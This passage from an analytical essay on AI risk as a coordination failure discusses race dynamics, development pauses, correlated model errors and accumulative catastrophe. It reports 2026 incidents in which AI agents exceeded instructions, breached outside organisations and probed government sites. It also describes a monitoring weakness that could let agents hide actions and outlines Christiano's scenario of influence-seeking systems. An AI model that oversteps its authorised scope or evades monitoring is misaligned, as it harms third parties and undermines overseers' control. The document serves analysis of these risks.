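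*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that a group of more capable agents with similar misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. On this view, the July attack was a near miss, because it did limited harm but the way it happened shows that it could have been a catastrophe. This is one man's forecast, and he runs a competing company. But he added that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every developer should behave as if the July attack had been its own.

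Other cases emerged as OpenAI reviewed its agents' activity. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company's agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites during the summer. They found access keys for government data at the Department of Education but gathered only public information. In a case involving the Securities and Exchange Commission, they took public information and posted it elsewhere. In September a research model gained limited internet access, which OpenAI attributed to a configuration error. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

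Anthropic gave a similar explanation. In July, it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations it had misconfigured, Anadolu Agency reported.

Careful companies make configuration errors too, so the errors alone don't prove recklessness, but their number suggests that developers were running very capable agents in environments they hadn't properly secured. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

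The incidents also affected outsiders before any release, which the testing-time model doesn't account for because it treats testing as harmless to them. Another month of tests in the same insecure environment might have helped the company find faults in the AI model, but it would also have given the agents another month to reach other people's computers. If deployment means gaining influence in the world, then for systems like these deployment can begin during testing.

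### Pauses, delays and a shelved model

Developers have also accepted delays for safety, and some of those in 2026 were expensive. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face attack. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally".

OpenAI paused again in September. Condon noted that the company announced the pause hours after the disclosure about government websites, but OpenAI later linked it to the research model that had gained internet access. The company had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and blocked internet access. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI has since said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure.

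OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters reported this in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. A company that cared only about speed would have released the model, especially as Anthropic had just released a new one. By Thanksgiving, however, OpenAI had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, so its customers waited less than two months longer than planned for a new Astra model.

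In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, though no accident had preceded this latest delay. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that the start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to give Anthropic time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment.

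He called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued, and the company said it would wait longer if the improvements weren't ready by January.

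Nobody outside Anthropic can say what the delay cost, but the company's revenue allows a rough upper estimate. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 45 per cent in three months. If the delay set all of the company's growth back six weeks, it would reduce revenue in a quarter of that size by about $2.6 billion. The cost was probably much smaller, because Anthropic kept selling and improving its existing models.

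*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, complains that Claude Opus 5.5 appeared ten days after Amodei's September essay and that two more models followed on 9 November, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading. The blogger also objects that no outsider saw the original date for pretraining or can confirm the new one, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough. The shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, though he concedes that index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

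The blogger believes that Anthropic did delay something, because its prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. That seems right, and it makes the delay better evidence than an executive's essay alone. He also reports an earlier and longer delay. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic gave a few trusted organisations access in April, but kept the model from everyone else because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software.

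OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence of caution than Anthropic's delay. After a public accident, a company faces angry politicians, worried customers and possible lawsuits, so pausing for two weeks may be its least damaging option. Anthropic had less outside pressure to stop when it did. Still, the shelved model, the Mythos delay and the postponed training run all suggest that competition leaves developers some room for caution, enough for delays of weeks and sometimes months. Mowshowitz (2026), a critic who thinks Anthropic's standards are much too low, acknowledges in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it sets it back in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

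### Calls for a common pace

Many people inside the companies think competition discourages caution. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that society may need the option to buy time as AI research becomes automated, but that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately.

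In his September essay, Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, because AI's growing role in building its own successors had drastically sped up progress since the summer, and because of the Hugging Face attack. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argued that researchers can learn a lot from current models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

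His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two require agreement from other companies and governments.

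*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on the day the essay appeared. Three days earlier, OpenAI had already asked for the race to slow, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). In November, OpenAI complained in *People must remain in control of the future* that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It wants shared standards so that the more cautious companies don't fall behind.

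These statements describe a commons problem, but they are also easy to make. A leading company may welcome rules that would burden the companies behind it, and it can conveniently say "we would stop if the others did" if the others never will. An article in Lawfare quotes one market leader as expecting to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, but no company can yet check whether another has.

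Antitrust law may also be an obstacle. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from cooperating on safety even when the cooperation is demonstrably beneficial. An agreement between competitors to delay their products looks a lot like a cartel. The US government is not pressing for such an agreement either, and President Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes". By October, The Information had described in *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

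Amodei also believes that competition can improve safety, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. This is a real mechanism, but it should work best for practices that job candidates can see and other companies can easily copy, and a long delay is hard to copy. Amodei also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", and admits that a company that takes the lead to improve others' practices speeds up the whole field.

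### What vehicle inspections add

AI has too few leading companies and too short a history for anyone to measure with much confidence how competition affects safety. Other industries offer far more data. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examines vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where private garages decide whether a car is clean enough to stay on the road. Drivers usually want to pass, so a garage can please its customers by wrongly passing dirty cars, which exposes everyone else to the exhaust.

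Using 28 million tests from more than 11,000 garages, the researchers found that garages with more competitors nearby passed vehicles at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The second finding helps explain the first, because a strict garage has more to fear when drivers can easily go elsewhere. New garages also appeared to use leniency to win customers.

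The study is a closer parallel to AI than the study of structural biologists described earlier, where haste reduced the quality of the researchers' own product. Here the customer benefits and the harm falls on outsiders, as it would with a risk externality from AI. The case also resembles the GPT-4o update, whose trial users liked the version that OpenAI later judged unsafe.

AI companies differ from the garages in at least three ways. They can compete on price and quality, whereas the state restricted what garages could charge, which left them fewer honest ways to compete. Many of their business customers want an AI system that stays within its instructions, while every driver wants a pass. And a handful of famous companies is easier to watch than thousands of small garages. The study makes it more plausible that competition erodes safety where customers don't bear the harm, but the size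 of the effect could be quite different for AI.

### How cautious would they be alone?

Every frontier developer has had close rivals in these years, so nobody can compare how the same company behaves with and without them. The closest alternative is to compare one company over time. OpenAI's testers had up to six months with GPT-4, before most of today's competition existed, and in some cases less than a week with o3. But in between, OpenAI automated many of its tests and learned a lot from earlier models about what to look for, so it is unclear how much of the change is due to rivalry.

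Anthropic is trying out a rule under which it waits 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait about 60 to 90 days when a model is much more capable than its predecessors. The wait he recommends for everyone is about four to six times as long as the one his company is trying alone. Fear of falling behind may explain some of the difference. Some of it may also be because the 14-day rule is an experiment, or because a long wait is easier to recommend than to carry out.

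A company in the testing-time model stops testing too soon even without rivals, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

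## How small risks add up to a catastrophe

In the testing-time example, a company without close rivals released its model with a residual risk of 0.2 per cent, or 1 in 500. Few people would call a single risk of that size a threat to civilization, but many such risks together could be, depending on how they combine.

Small risks from releasing misaligned AI systems can add up to a catastrophe in three ways. Each release can slightly damage something everyone relies on, such as computer security, public trust or human control of institutions, until the accumulated damage makes it fail. Greenhouse gas emissions mainly add up in this way. Each release can also carry a small probability of causing the whole catastrophe, so the overall risk grows with the number of releases even if most do no damage. Finally, systems can interact, so that failures that would be harmless alone make one another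 worse.

### Damage that accumulates

Suppose that each release slightly weakens computer security, perhaps because software written by AI contains faults that attackers can use. Each release does one unit of damage, 50 releases happen a year, and engineers repair a fifth of the accumulated damage annually. The damage levels off at 250 units, when the engineers repair 50 units a year, as much as the releases add. If society can withstand 300 units, no catastrophe occurs. But if the engineers repair only a tenth each year, the damage rises toward 500 units and passes 300 in the ninth year.

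The speed of repair therefore matters as much as the harm from each release. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, describes rapid patching as an underappreciated benefit of a fast-moving technology, because developers rebuild large parts of their systems every few months and remove old weaknesses in the process. This is a good reason to doubt that security must keep getting worse. It is less reassuring about damage to public trust or to people's control over their institutions, because software updates can't restore either.

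Researchers have studied shared thresholds in laboratory games, usually with climate change in mind. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes a game in which students played in groups of six and started with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay nothing, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost the rest of their money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the group.

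When the probability of loss was 90 per cent, half of the groups reached the target and the others narrowly missed it. At 50 and 10 per cent, nearly all the groups fell short. Paying a fair share of €20 left each player with €20. If a group paid nothing, each player could expect to keep €36 at 10 per cent, so ignoring the target was the better choice. At 50 per cent, paying and not paying were equally good. At 90 per cent, players in a group that paid nothing could expect to keep only €4 each, yet half of the groups still failed.

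### When nobody knows the threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know how much they need to contribute, as Milinski's players did. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at 10 cents each and another ten at €1 each. Every chip earned each member of the group 5 cents, but if the group bought too few, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a non-binding group target and made non-binding pledges of their own.

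When students knew their group needed 150 chips, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. All ten avoided it when they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, nine of the ten groups bought so few that they were certain to lose, and the tenth had a 93 per cent chance of losing. On average, these groups proposed 166 chips, pledged 158 and bought 77.

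If the threshold is 150 chips and the other players will buy 149, the last chip costs €1 and saves its buyer €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip after the hundredth reduces the chance of a loss by 1 percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer. With the 5-cent payment, the buyer gains 20 cents from a chip that costs €1. The ten players together gain €2 from it, so each wants the others to buy it.

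By the same arithmetic, cooperation should survive only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four of ten groups avoided the loss for certain and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding it. When it lay between 140 and 160, no group avoided it. The paper's results for a known threshold and for the widest range are identical to the 2012 results, so they appear to be the same data, not a replication.

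A warning might arrive after people have seen some of the damage. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested such a warning in a game much like Milinski's. Of the groups that knew they needed $120, 90 per cent raised it. Only 30 per cent raised that much when the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Other groups began with the same uncertainty but learned halfway through that the threshold was between $108 and $132, and 70 per cent of them raised $120. When the warning gave a wider range, $84 to $156, only 40 per cent did.

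With ten groups in each version, the difference between 30 and 70 per cent could be due to chance. Even after the precise warning, only two groups in ten raised the $132 that would have made them safe. But Hurlstone and colleagues also cite evidence that people contribute more when facing an uncertain threshold than when facing none.

These were games between students for small sums, with no government to enforce pledges. The results are still discouraging for AI, because nobody can give even a rough range for how much loss of trust or human control a society can survive, and there is no agreed unit for measuring it. The students also understood the danger, so telling developers about the risk would not be enough.

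### Many small chances

Suppose that each of n releases has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, and that the releases are independent. The probability that none of them causes one is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this formula to the residual risks of the three companies in the testing-time example. One has close rivals, one does not, and one tests for as long as society would want.

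| Residual risk of each release | 10 releases | 200 releases | 1,000 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 33% | 86% |
| 0.002% | 0.02% | 0.4% | 2% |

Over 200 releases, a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe per release adds up to a one-in-three chance, while a 0.002 per cent risk adds up to a chance of 1 in 250. The extra 46 weeks of testing, which looked like a modest precaution for a single model, would therefore prevent nearly all of the danger. Without it, cancelling any one release would reduce the total risk only from 33.0 to 32.9 per cent.

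The average risk can be misleading if some developers are much less careful than others. If 199 releases each carried a risk of 0.002 per cent and one carried a risk of 5 per cent, the total would be 5.4 per cent, nearly all of it from the one careless release. Stopping that developer would reduce the total far more than making everybody slightly safer.

Any constant risk per release, however small, makes catastrophe almost certain if releases continue long enough. At 0.2 per cent per release, the total risk passes 50 per cent after about 350 releases. But the risk need not be constant. If the first release carried a risk of 0.2 per cent and each later one was 1 per cent less risky than the one before, the total would never exceed about 18 per cent, even if releases continued forever, because the risks would shrink quickly enough for their sum to stay finite.

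The total risk can approach certainty even if the risk from each new release falls towards zero. This would happen slowly if the tenth release were a tenth as risky as the first, the hundredth a hundredth as risky, and so on. This has no practical importance, because the total would reach one half only after more releases than there are atoms in the observable universe.

The risk from each release could rise or fall over time. Developers learn from accidents, as OpenAI did when it fixed the flaws its agents had exploited, and better models may help researchers find faults in other models. But newer models are more capable, and people give them more to do. If each release were 1 per cent riskier than the last, the total risk over 200 releases would be about 72 per cent. Whether p is rising or falling therefore matters at least as much as its present value, and nobody has measured either.

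### Flaws in common

The formula assumes that the risk from each release is independent. But developers use similar methods and much of the same data, and a new model often inherits a lot from its predecessor. Suppose that all 200 models share a single dangerous flaw, which has a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and have no others. Either they all fail or none does, so the total risk is 0.2 per cent, the same as for one release. If three quarters of each model's 0.2 per cent risk came from the shared flaw and the rest from faults of its own, the total would be about 10 per cent.

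Shared flaws thus reduce the danger if a single failure is enough for a catastrophe, and increase it if society can absorb a few failures but not many at once. Suppose a catastrophe requires at least ten of the 200 models to fail at the same time. If they fail independently, each with a probability of 0.2 per cent, the chance is less than 1 in 10 billion. If they share the flaw and so fail together, it is 1 in 500.

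There is now a good deal of evidence that different models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did highly accurate models from different companies.

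More recent tests give similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84 per cent of the questions, compared with about 90 per cent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98 per cent of the questions, but correct answers were sometimes outvoted.

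Some of this agreement may be due more to the questions than to the models, since one wrong answer is often more tempting than the rest. Programming is a better test because a program can go wrong in many ways. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and let groups of programs vote on the right output. With five programs voting, average reliability rose from 88 to 91 per cent, less than half the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. Mixing programs from different models helped only partly. Nogueira and colleagues point out that separate teams of human programmers also tend to fail on the same inputs, so the problem isn't unique to AI.

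*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models that forecast 568 events. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome. The outcomes were the same for all three models, which raises the correlation and makes it less informative than it looks. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, even if they had never influenced each other.

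None of this evidence concerns misalignment directly. Two models could misread the same statute without both being inclined to deceive people. The incidents of 2026 are more relevant, because agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all accessed external systems without permission. That suggests a shared tendency, though the companies may have made the same mistake in setting up their tests.

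Many users also depend on the same models, so they share any flaws in those models even if every developer's model is different. Bengio and colleagues warn that a few models support applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can spread to all of them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that three companies supplied 88 per cent of the language models that businesses accessed through developers' interfaces in late 2025. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* counters that most application developers keep a backup from a second provider. A backup protects well against an outage at the first provider, but less well against a mistake that both providers' models make.

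### Failures that set off other failures

AI systems can do harm together even when nothing is seriously wrong with any one of them. Suppose one system writes software and two others check it, each missing 5 per cent of the faults. If the checkers miss faults independently, only 0.25 per cent of the faults get past both. If they miss the same faults, 5 per cent do, twenty times as many. Kim and colleagues found signs of such shared errors when they used one model to mark the answers of others. The marker overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

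*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which AI agents traded an asset alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the agents had accurate information about the asset's true value, adding more of them kept the price closer to that value. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. In a market of only misled agents, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders, because the agents all made the same mistake, while random mistakes tend to cancel out.

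In a separate test of seven models, Ross and colleagues found that more capable models traded more alike, after accounting for the gap between price and value. Seven models are too few to establish a general rule, and the market experiment used only a few small or mid-sized ones. Real markets also have people who can profit by betting against a mistaken crowd. But testing any of these agents alone would not have shown how much damage they could do together.

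*What failure looks like* (2019), an influential essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a larger failure of this sort. Neither of its two scenarios depends on one system suddenly seizing power. In one, people use AI to pursue what they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes or higher profits, instead of what they want, such as safety and useful products. The figures improve while the things people care about get worse, and society eventually becomes too complicated for anyone to fix.

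In Christiano's other scenario, training sometimes produces systems that seek influence, because influence helps them score well. These systems behave well as long as people can still correct them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes a few automated systems to malfunction. Their failures disrupt the conditions other systems rely on, so those systems fail too, and people can't regain control.

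A simple model shows why such a cascade could come as a surprise. Suppose each failure sets off m further failures on average. If m is below 1, the expected total from one initial failure, including that one, is 1/(1 − m). The total is 2 when m is 0.5, 10 when m is 0.9, and 100 when m is 0.99. Once m exceeds 1, the cascade may continue until no systems are left to disrupt. A company that connects one more AI agent to a bank or a power grid might raise m by a tiny amount without doing visible damage, but the same increase adds far more expected failures when m is already close to 1.

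### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh uses this kind of gradual weakening to distinguish accumulative risk from decisive risk. In an accumulative catastrophe, lesser harms wear down a society's ability to recover until a shock it would once have survived brings it down. Her examples include manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, lost trust, economic disruption and violations of rights, each of which can aggravate the others.

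In accumulative risk, harms add up and interact. The damage builds up slowly, but the final collapse can be quick. The risk is hard to measure because a society close to collapse may look much like one that is far from it until the shock arrives.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower process that needs no final shock. Companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people as workers, customers, taxpayers, soldiers and voters. As AI takes over more of this work, they have less need to serve those interests. Changes in the economy, culture and politics reinforce each other. For example, a company that earns its money from AI can use that money to influence the laws that might have protected its former workers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence this way, even if AI improves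 only in small steps and no system is openly hostile.

This argument extends beyond misaligned AI as defined here. Even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted, the owners' decisions could still leave most people without influence. More testing before release would not help much, because the systems would pass. Misalignment would make this worse, because people would be handing their influence to systems that don't reliably follow even their owners' wishes.

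Disempowerment would not necessarily meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation either, which requires mass death or a long economic collapse. World GDP might keep rising even as people lost control of the economy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one way the world could eventually reach that threshold, with AI displacing so many workers that people can no longer afford their basic needs. Job losses alone would not cause this, because a rich society could choose to support people who have no work.

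### Would people notice in time?

The main objection to all these gradual scenarios is that people notice when their lives get worse and do something about it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes the feedback that makes things worse but leaves out the feedback that would slow the process, such as protest, strikes, new laws and changes of opinion, and so treats people largely as onlookers.

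Jedlička's argument has plenty of historical support. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike for limits on the use of AI. He adds that workers now at risk are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. Europe, China and the United States are also regulating AI differently, so he expects their paths to diverge. A society that kept people in control could then serve as an example to others, or help them recover.

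The objection is a convincing argument against a smooth decline that nobody resists, but a weaker reason to expect a good outcome. Jedlička admits that the direct effects of early machine-breaking were often short-lived, and the machines spread anyway. In Barrett and Dannenberg's games, everyone saw the danger, but most groups still failed when they didn't know the threshold. Jedlička also thinks fear of advanced AI could provoke serious social conflict before the technology arrives, which might leave countries less able to manage it.

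Correction works best when harm is easy to see and easy to undo. OpenAI soon noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy and could restore the old version. A hospital or ministry that had relied on AI for ten years might be unable to go back, because the staff who once did the work would have left. People would also have to recognise the harm before that point, which would be hard if they were losing influence while the economy grew, because many of the usual statistics would look good.

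## Where the likeness to climate change holds and where it fails

A slow loss of control to AI resembles climate change because people notice the harm from both late and can't easily undo it. But it only counts as a Type-2b vulnerability if it also meets the conditions described earlier.

The AI case involves ordinary motives, since developers release models early to win customers, make money or keep up with rivals. No institution adequately governs these releases, and companies still largely decide for themselves when a model is ready. Whether the combined harm would amount to devastation depends on risks that nobody has measured. The main doubts about the classification concern how many actors there are and how much each contributes.

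*The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, argues that AI development has the same basic structure as climate change and other well-known coordination failures. It lists five conditions: there are several independent actors, their choices harm others, each actor does better by making the harmful choice whatever the others do, the result is worse for everyone than mutual restraint, and there are obstacles to enforcing an agreement. These conditions help identify a coordination failure, but they can't distinguish Type-2b from Type-2a, because they can hold for two superpowers as well as for a billion drivers. The paper also applies them to security dilemmas, in which states arm because their rivals do.

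### Few developers, many deployers

Bostrom describes the actors in a Type-2b case as "individually insignificant". That description does not fit OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, because only a handful of companies build frontier models.

But responsibility for climate change is more concentrated than it looks. According to *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a Resources article written after the 2007 Bali climate conference, the two largest emitters, the United States and China, were each responsible for up to a quarter of the problem. A country with anything near that share is significant, even though a single driver isn't. If climate change counts as diffuse because so many people burn the fuel, AI might too, because so many people use it.

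These users include deployers, the companies, public agencies and individuals that use AI systems and decide what the systems may do. A firm that lets an AI agent pay its invoices has an ordinary reason to do so, but it may add a little to the danger. There are enough deployers to fit Type-2b, and most add an insignificant amount of risk on their own.

However, most businesses get their models from very few suppliers. A supplier that finds a fault can correct it for all its customers at once. Drivers would be in a similar position if three firms made nearly all the world's engines and could replace them overnight.

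Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, remove this point of control. Once thousands of people have copied a model, its developer can't withdraw it. How soon this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. If the lag is 26 weeks, only a few companies would control a dangerous ability for the first half-year after it appeared in a closed model. After that, anyone with suitable computers could deploy it. Bostrom describes a similar period for technologies that at first require special equipment or expertise, and suggests it could give societies time to introduce other safeguards.

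The lag also limits what frontier developers can achieve by waiting. In the testing example, society wanted a company to test for 46 weeks longer than it would choose to. If all the frontier developers waited that long while open-weight developers kept their pace, the open-weight models would be 20 weeks ahead. The open-weight developers might slow down too, if they depend on methods they learn from the leaders. Still, many people could later control a danger that only a few companies control today, so the same technology could move from Type-2a towards Type-2b.

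### A slight harm or a slight chance

Bostrom defines Type-2b vulnerabilities in terms of "slightly damaging" actions. Car journeys fit this description because each one adds some carbon dioxide. An AI release with a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe will almost certainly not cause one, but if it does, the damage will be enormous.

One way to compare the two is by expected harm, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. In the earlier illustration of Bostrom's hypothetical private action, each act did about $100,000 of damage. A 0.2 per cent chance of the same $400 trillion catastrophe is an expected loss of $800 billion, which is eight million times as much and too large to count as slight.

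An act with only $100,000 of expected harm would have a one-in-4-billion chance of causing the catastrophe. If 4 billion people each took such a risk independently, the chance of disaster would be about 63 per cent. Small risks can therefore fit Type-2b, but they have to be far smaller than the residual risks in the testing example. One shop's AI agent might conceivably carry a risk that small, but a frontier model with a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe is too risky to fit Type-2b.

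### Castle Bravissimo

In note 29 of his paper, Bostrom explains why he puts the race to build superintelligence under Type-2a. He writes that "in unfavorable circumstances" a leading developer could have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and giving up the lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

The note is part of his discussion of an imaginary disaster he calls "Castle Bravissimo". The name comes from Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The bomb contained two isotopes of lithium, and the scientists assumed that only one would contribute to the explosion. They predicted a yield of 6 megatons, give or take 2. The other isotope contributed even more than the first, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

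Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the scientists made their error in this calculation rather than the one about igniting the atmosphere. In his hypothetical Castle Bravissimo, they get the atmosphere wrong. He puts the version with a known 1 per cent risk, described earlier, under Type-2a because a powerful actor had the ability and a reason to impose the risk, even though nobody intended any destruction and the disaster was unlikely.

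By the same reasoning, a chance of harm can count under Type-2b if a great many actors each add a tiny amount to it. How to classify AI therefore depends on how much of the danger any one actor controls, not on whether the harm is certain.

### Counting releases instead of companies

A defender of the Type-2b reading can reply that the danger comes from many decisions, not from the single decisive launch described in Bostrom's note. Over the years, each developer releases many models and thousands of deployers use each one, so there are again the "great many" decisions that Type-2b requires.

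Consider the 200 releases from the previous section, each with an independent 0.2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 33 per cent. If 200 companies made one release each and one company withdrew, the total would fall to 32.9 per cent. If four companies made 50 releases each and one withdrew, it would fall to 26 per cent. The number of releases is the same, but in the second case one company's board can remove about a fifth of the risk.

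The reply becomes stronger if rivals replace whatever a cautious company gives up. If the other three companies made 40 of the 50 missing releases, the total risk would fall only to about 32 per cent, and a company with a quarter of the market would have almost as little influence as a driver. Similarly, Resources warns that if only a few countries act to cut emissions, fuel-intensive industries will probably move elsewhere.

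A deployer's restraint is futile if another takes its place, but that isn't enough to make the vulnerability Type-2b. Bostrom writes that one actor's caution "may not help much" in a Type-2a case either. Counting deployers supports the Type-2b classification better than counting releases does, because deployers are separate decision-makers.

How the risks combine also affects the type.

| Source of the danger | Who could make a large difference | Closest type |
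|---|---|---|
| Many deployers each damage security or trust a little | A large share of the deployers together | Type-2b |
| A few developers make releases that each carry a small chance of catastrophe | Any large developer, unless rivals replace it | Type-2a |
| Billions of uses each carry a minute chance of catastrophe | A large share of the users together | Type-2b |
| Many connected systems disrupt one another | Many deployers together, or the operator of a central system | Mostly Type-2b |
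| All models share a flaw that nobody suspects | Whoever discovers the flaw | Type-0 |

Type-2b may cover AI failures that set off other failures, even though their harms don't simply add up as those of emissions do. One of Bostrom's examples of the type is a mob that kills anyone who refuses to join it and so keeps growing. Its members make one another more dangerous, as connected AI systems might.

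Researchers have paid relatively little attention to the possibility that individually safe AI systems may be unsafe together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of the literature on AI safety and AI ethics, found only six papers on this idea among those connecting the two fields, making it the rarest theme in that part of the study.

### Would coordinated developers go ahead?

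Bostrom distinguishes Type-0 from the other types by whether the key actors would have proceeded even with adequate coordination. In a Type-0 case they would have, so rivalry does not cause the disaster.

Many people in the AI industry think coordination would change what they do. If the employees and executives who have called for a common pace mean it, most of the danger is not Type-0. But the labs in Gan's model still built advanced AI under their common rule, only more slowly. Some risk would remain, and if the labs had seriously underestimated it, the resulting catastrophe would be Type-0. GPT-4o's sycophancy was a small mistake of this kind. An agreement among companies to run the same tests for longer would probably not have prevented it.

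It also matters who coordinates. Bostrom notes that even a physics experiment can involve a coordination problem, because the people who allocate science funding may not share the priorities of the public that pays for it. AI developers' priorities can differ from the public's in the same way. In the testing example, even a company without close rivals stopped testing too soon. If all developers agreed to behave like that company, they would no longer be racing, but they would still knowingly impose a risk of catastrophe on people who had no say in the agreement. They would accept that risk because they would bear only a small share of the harm.

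### An externality or a commons

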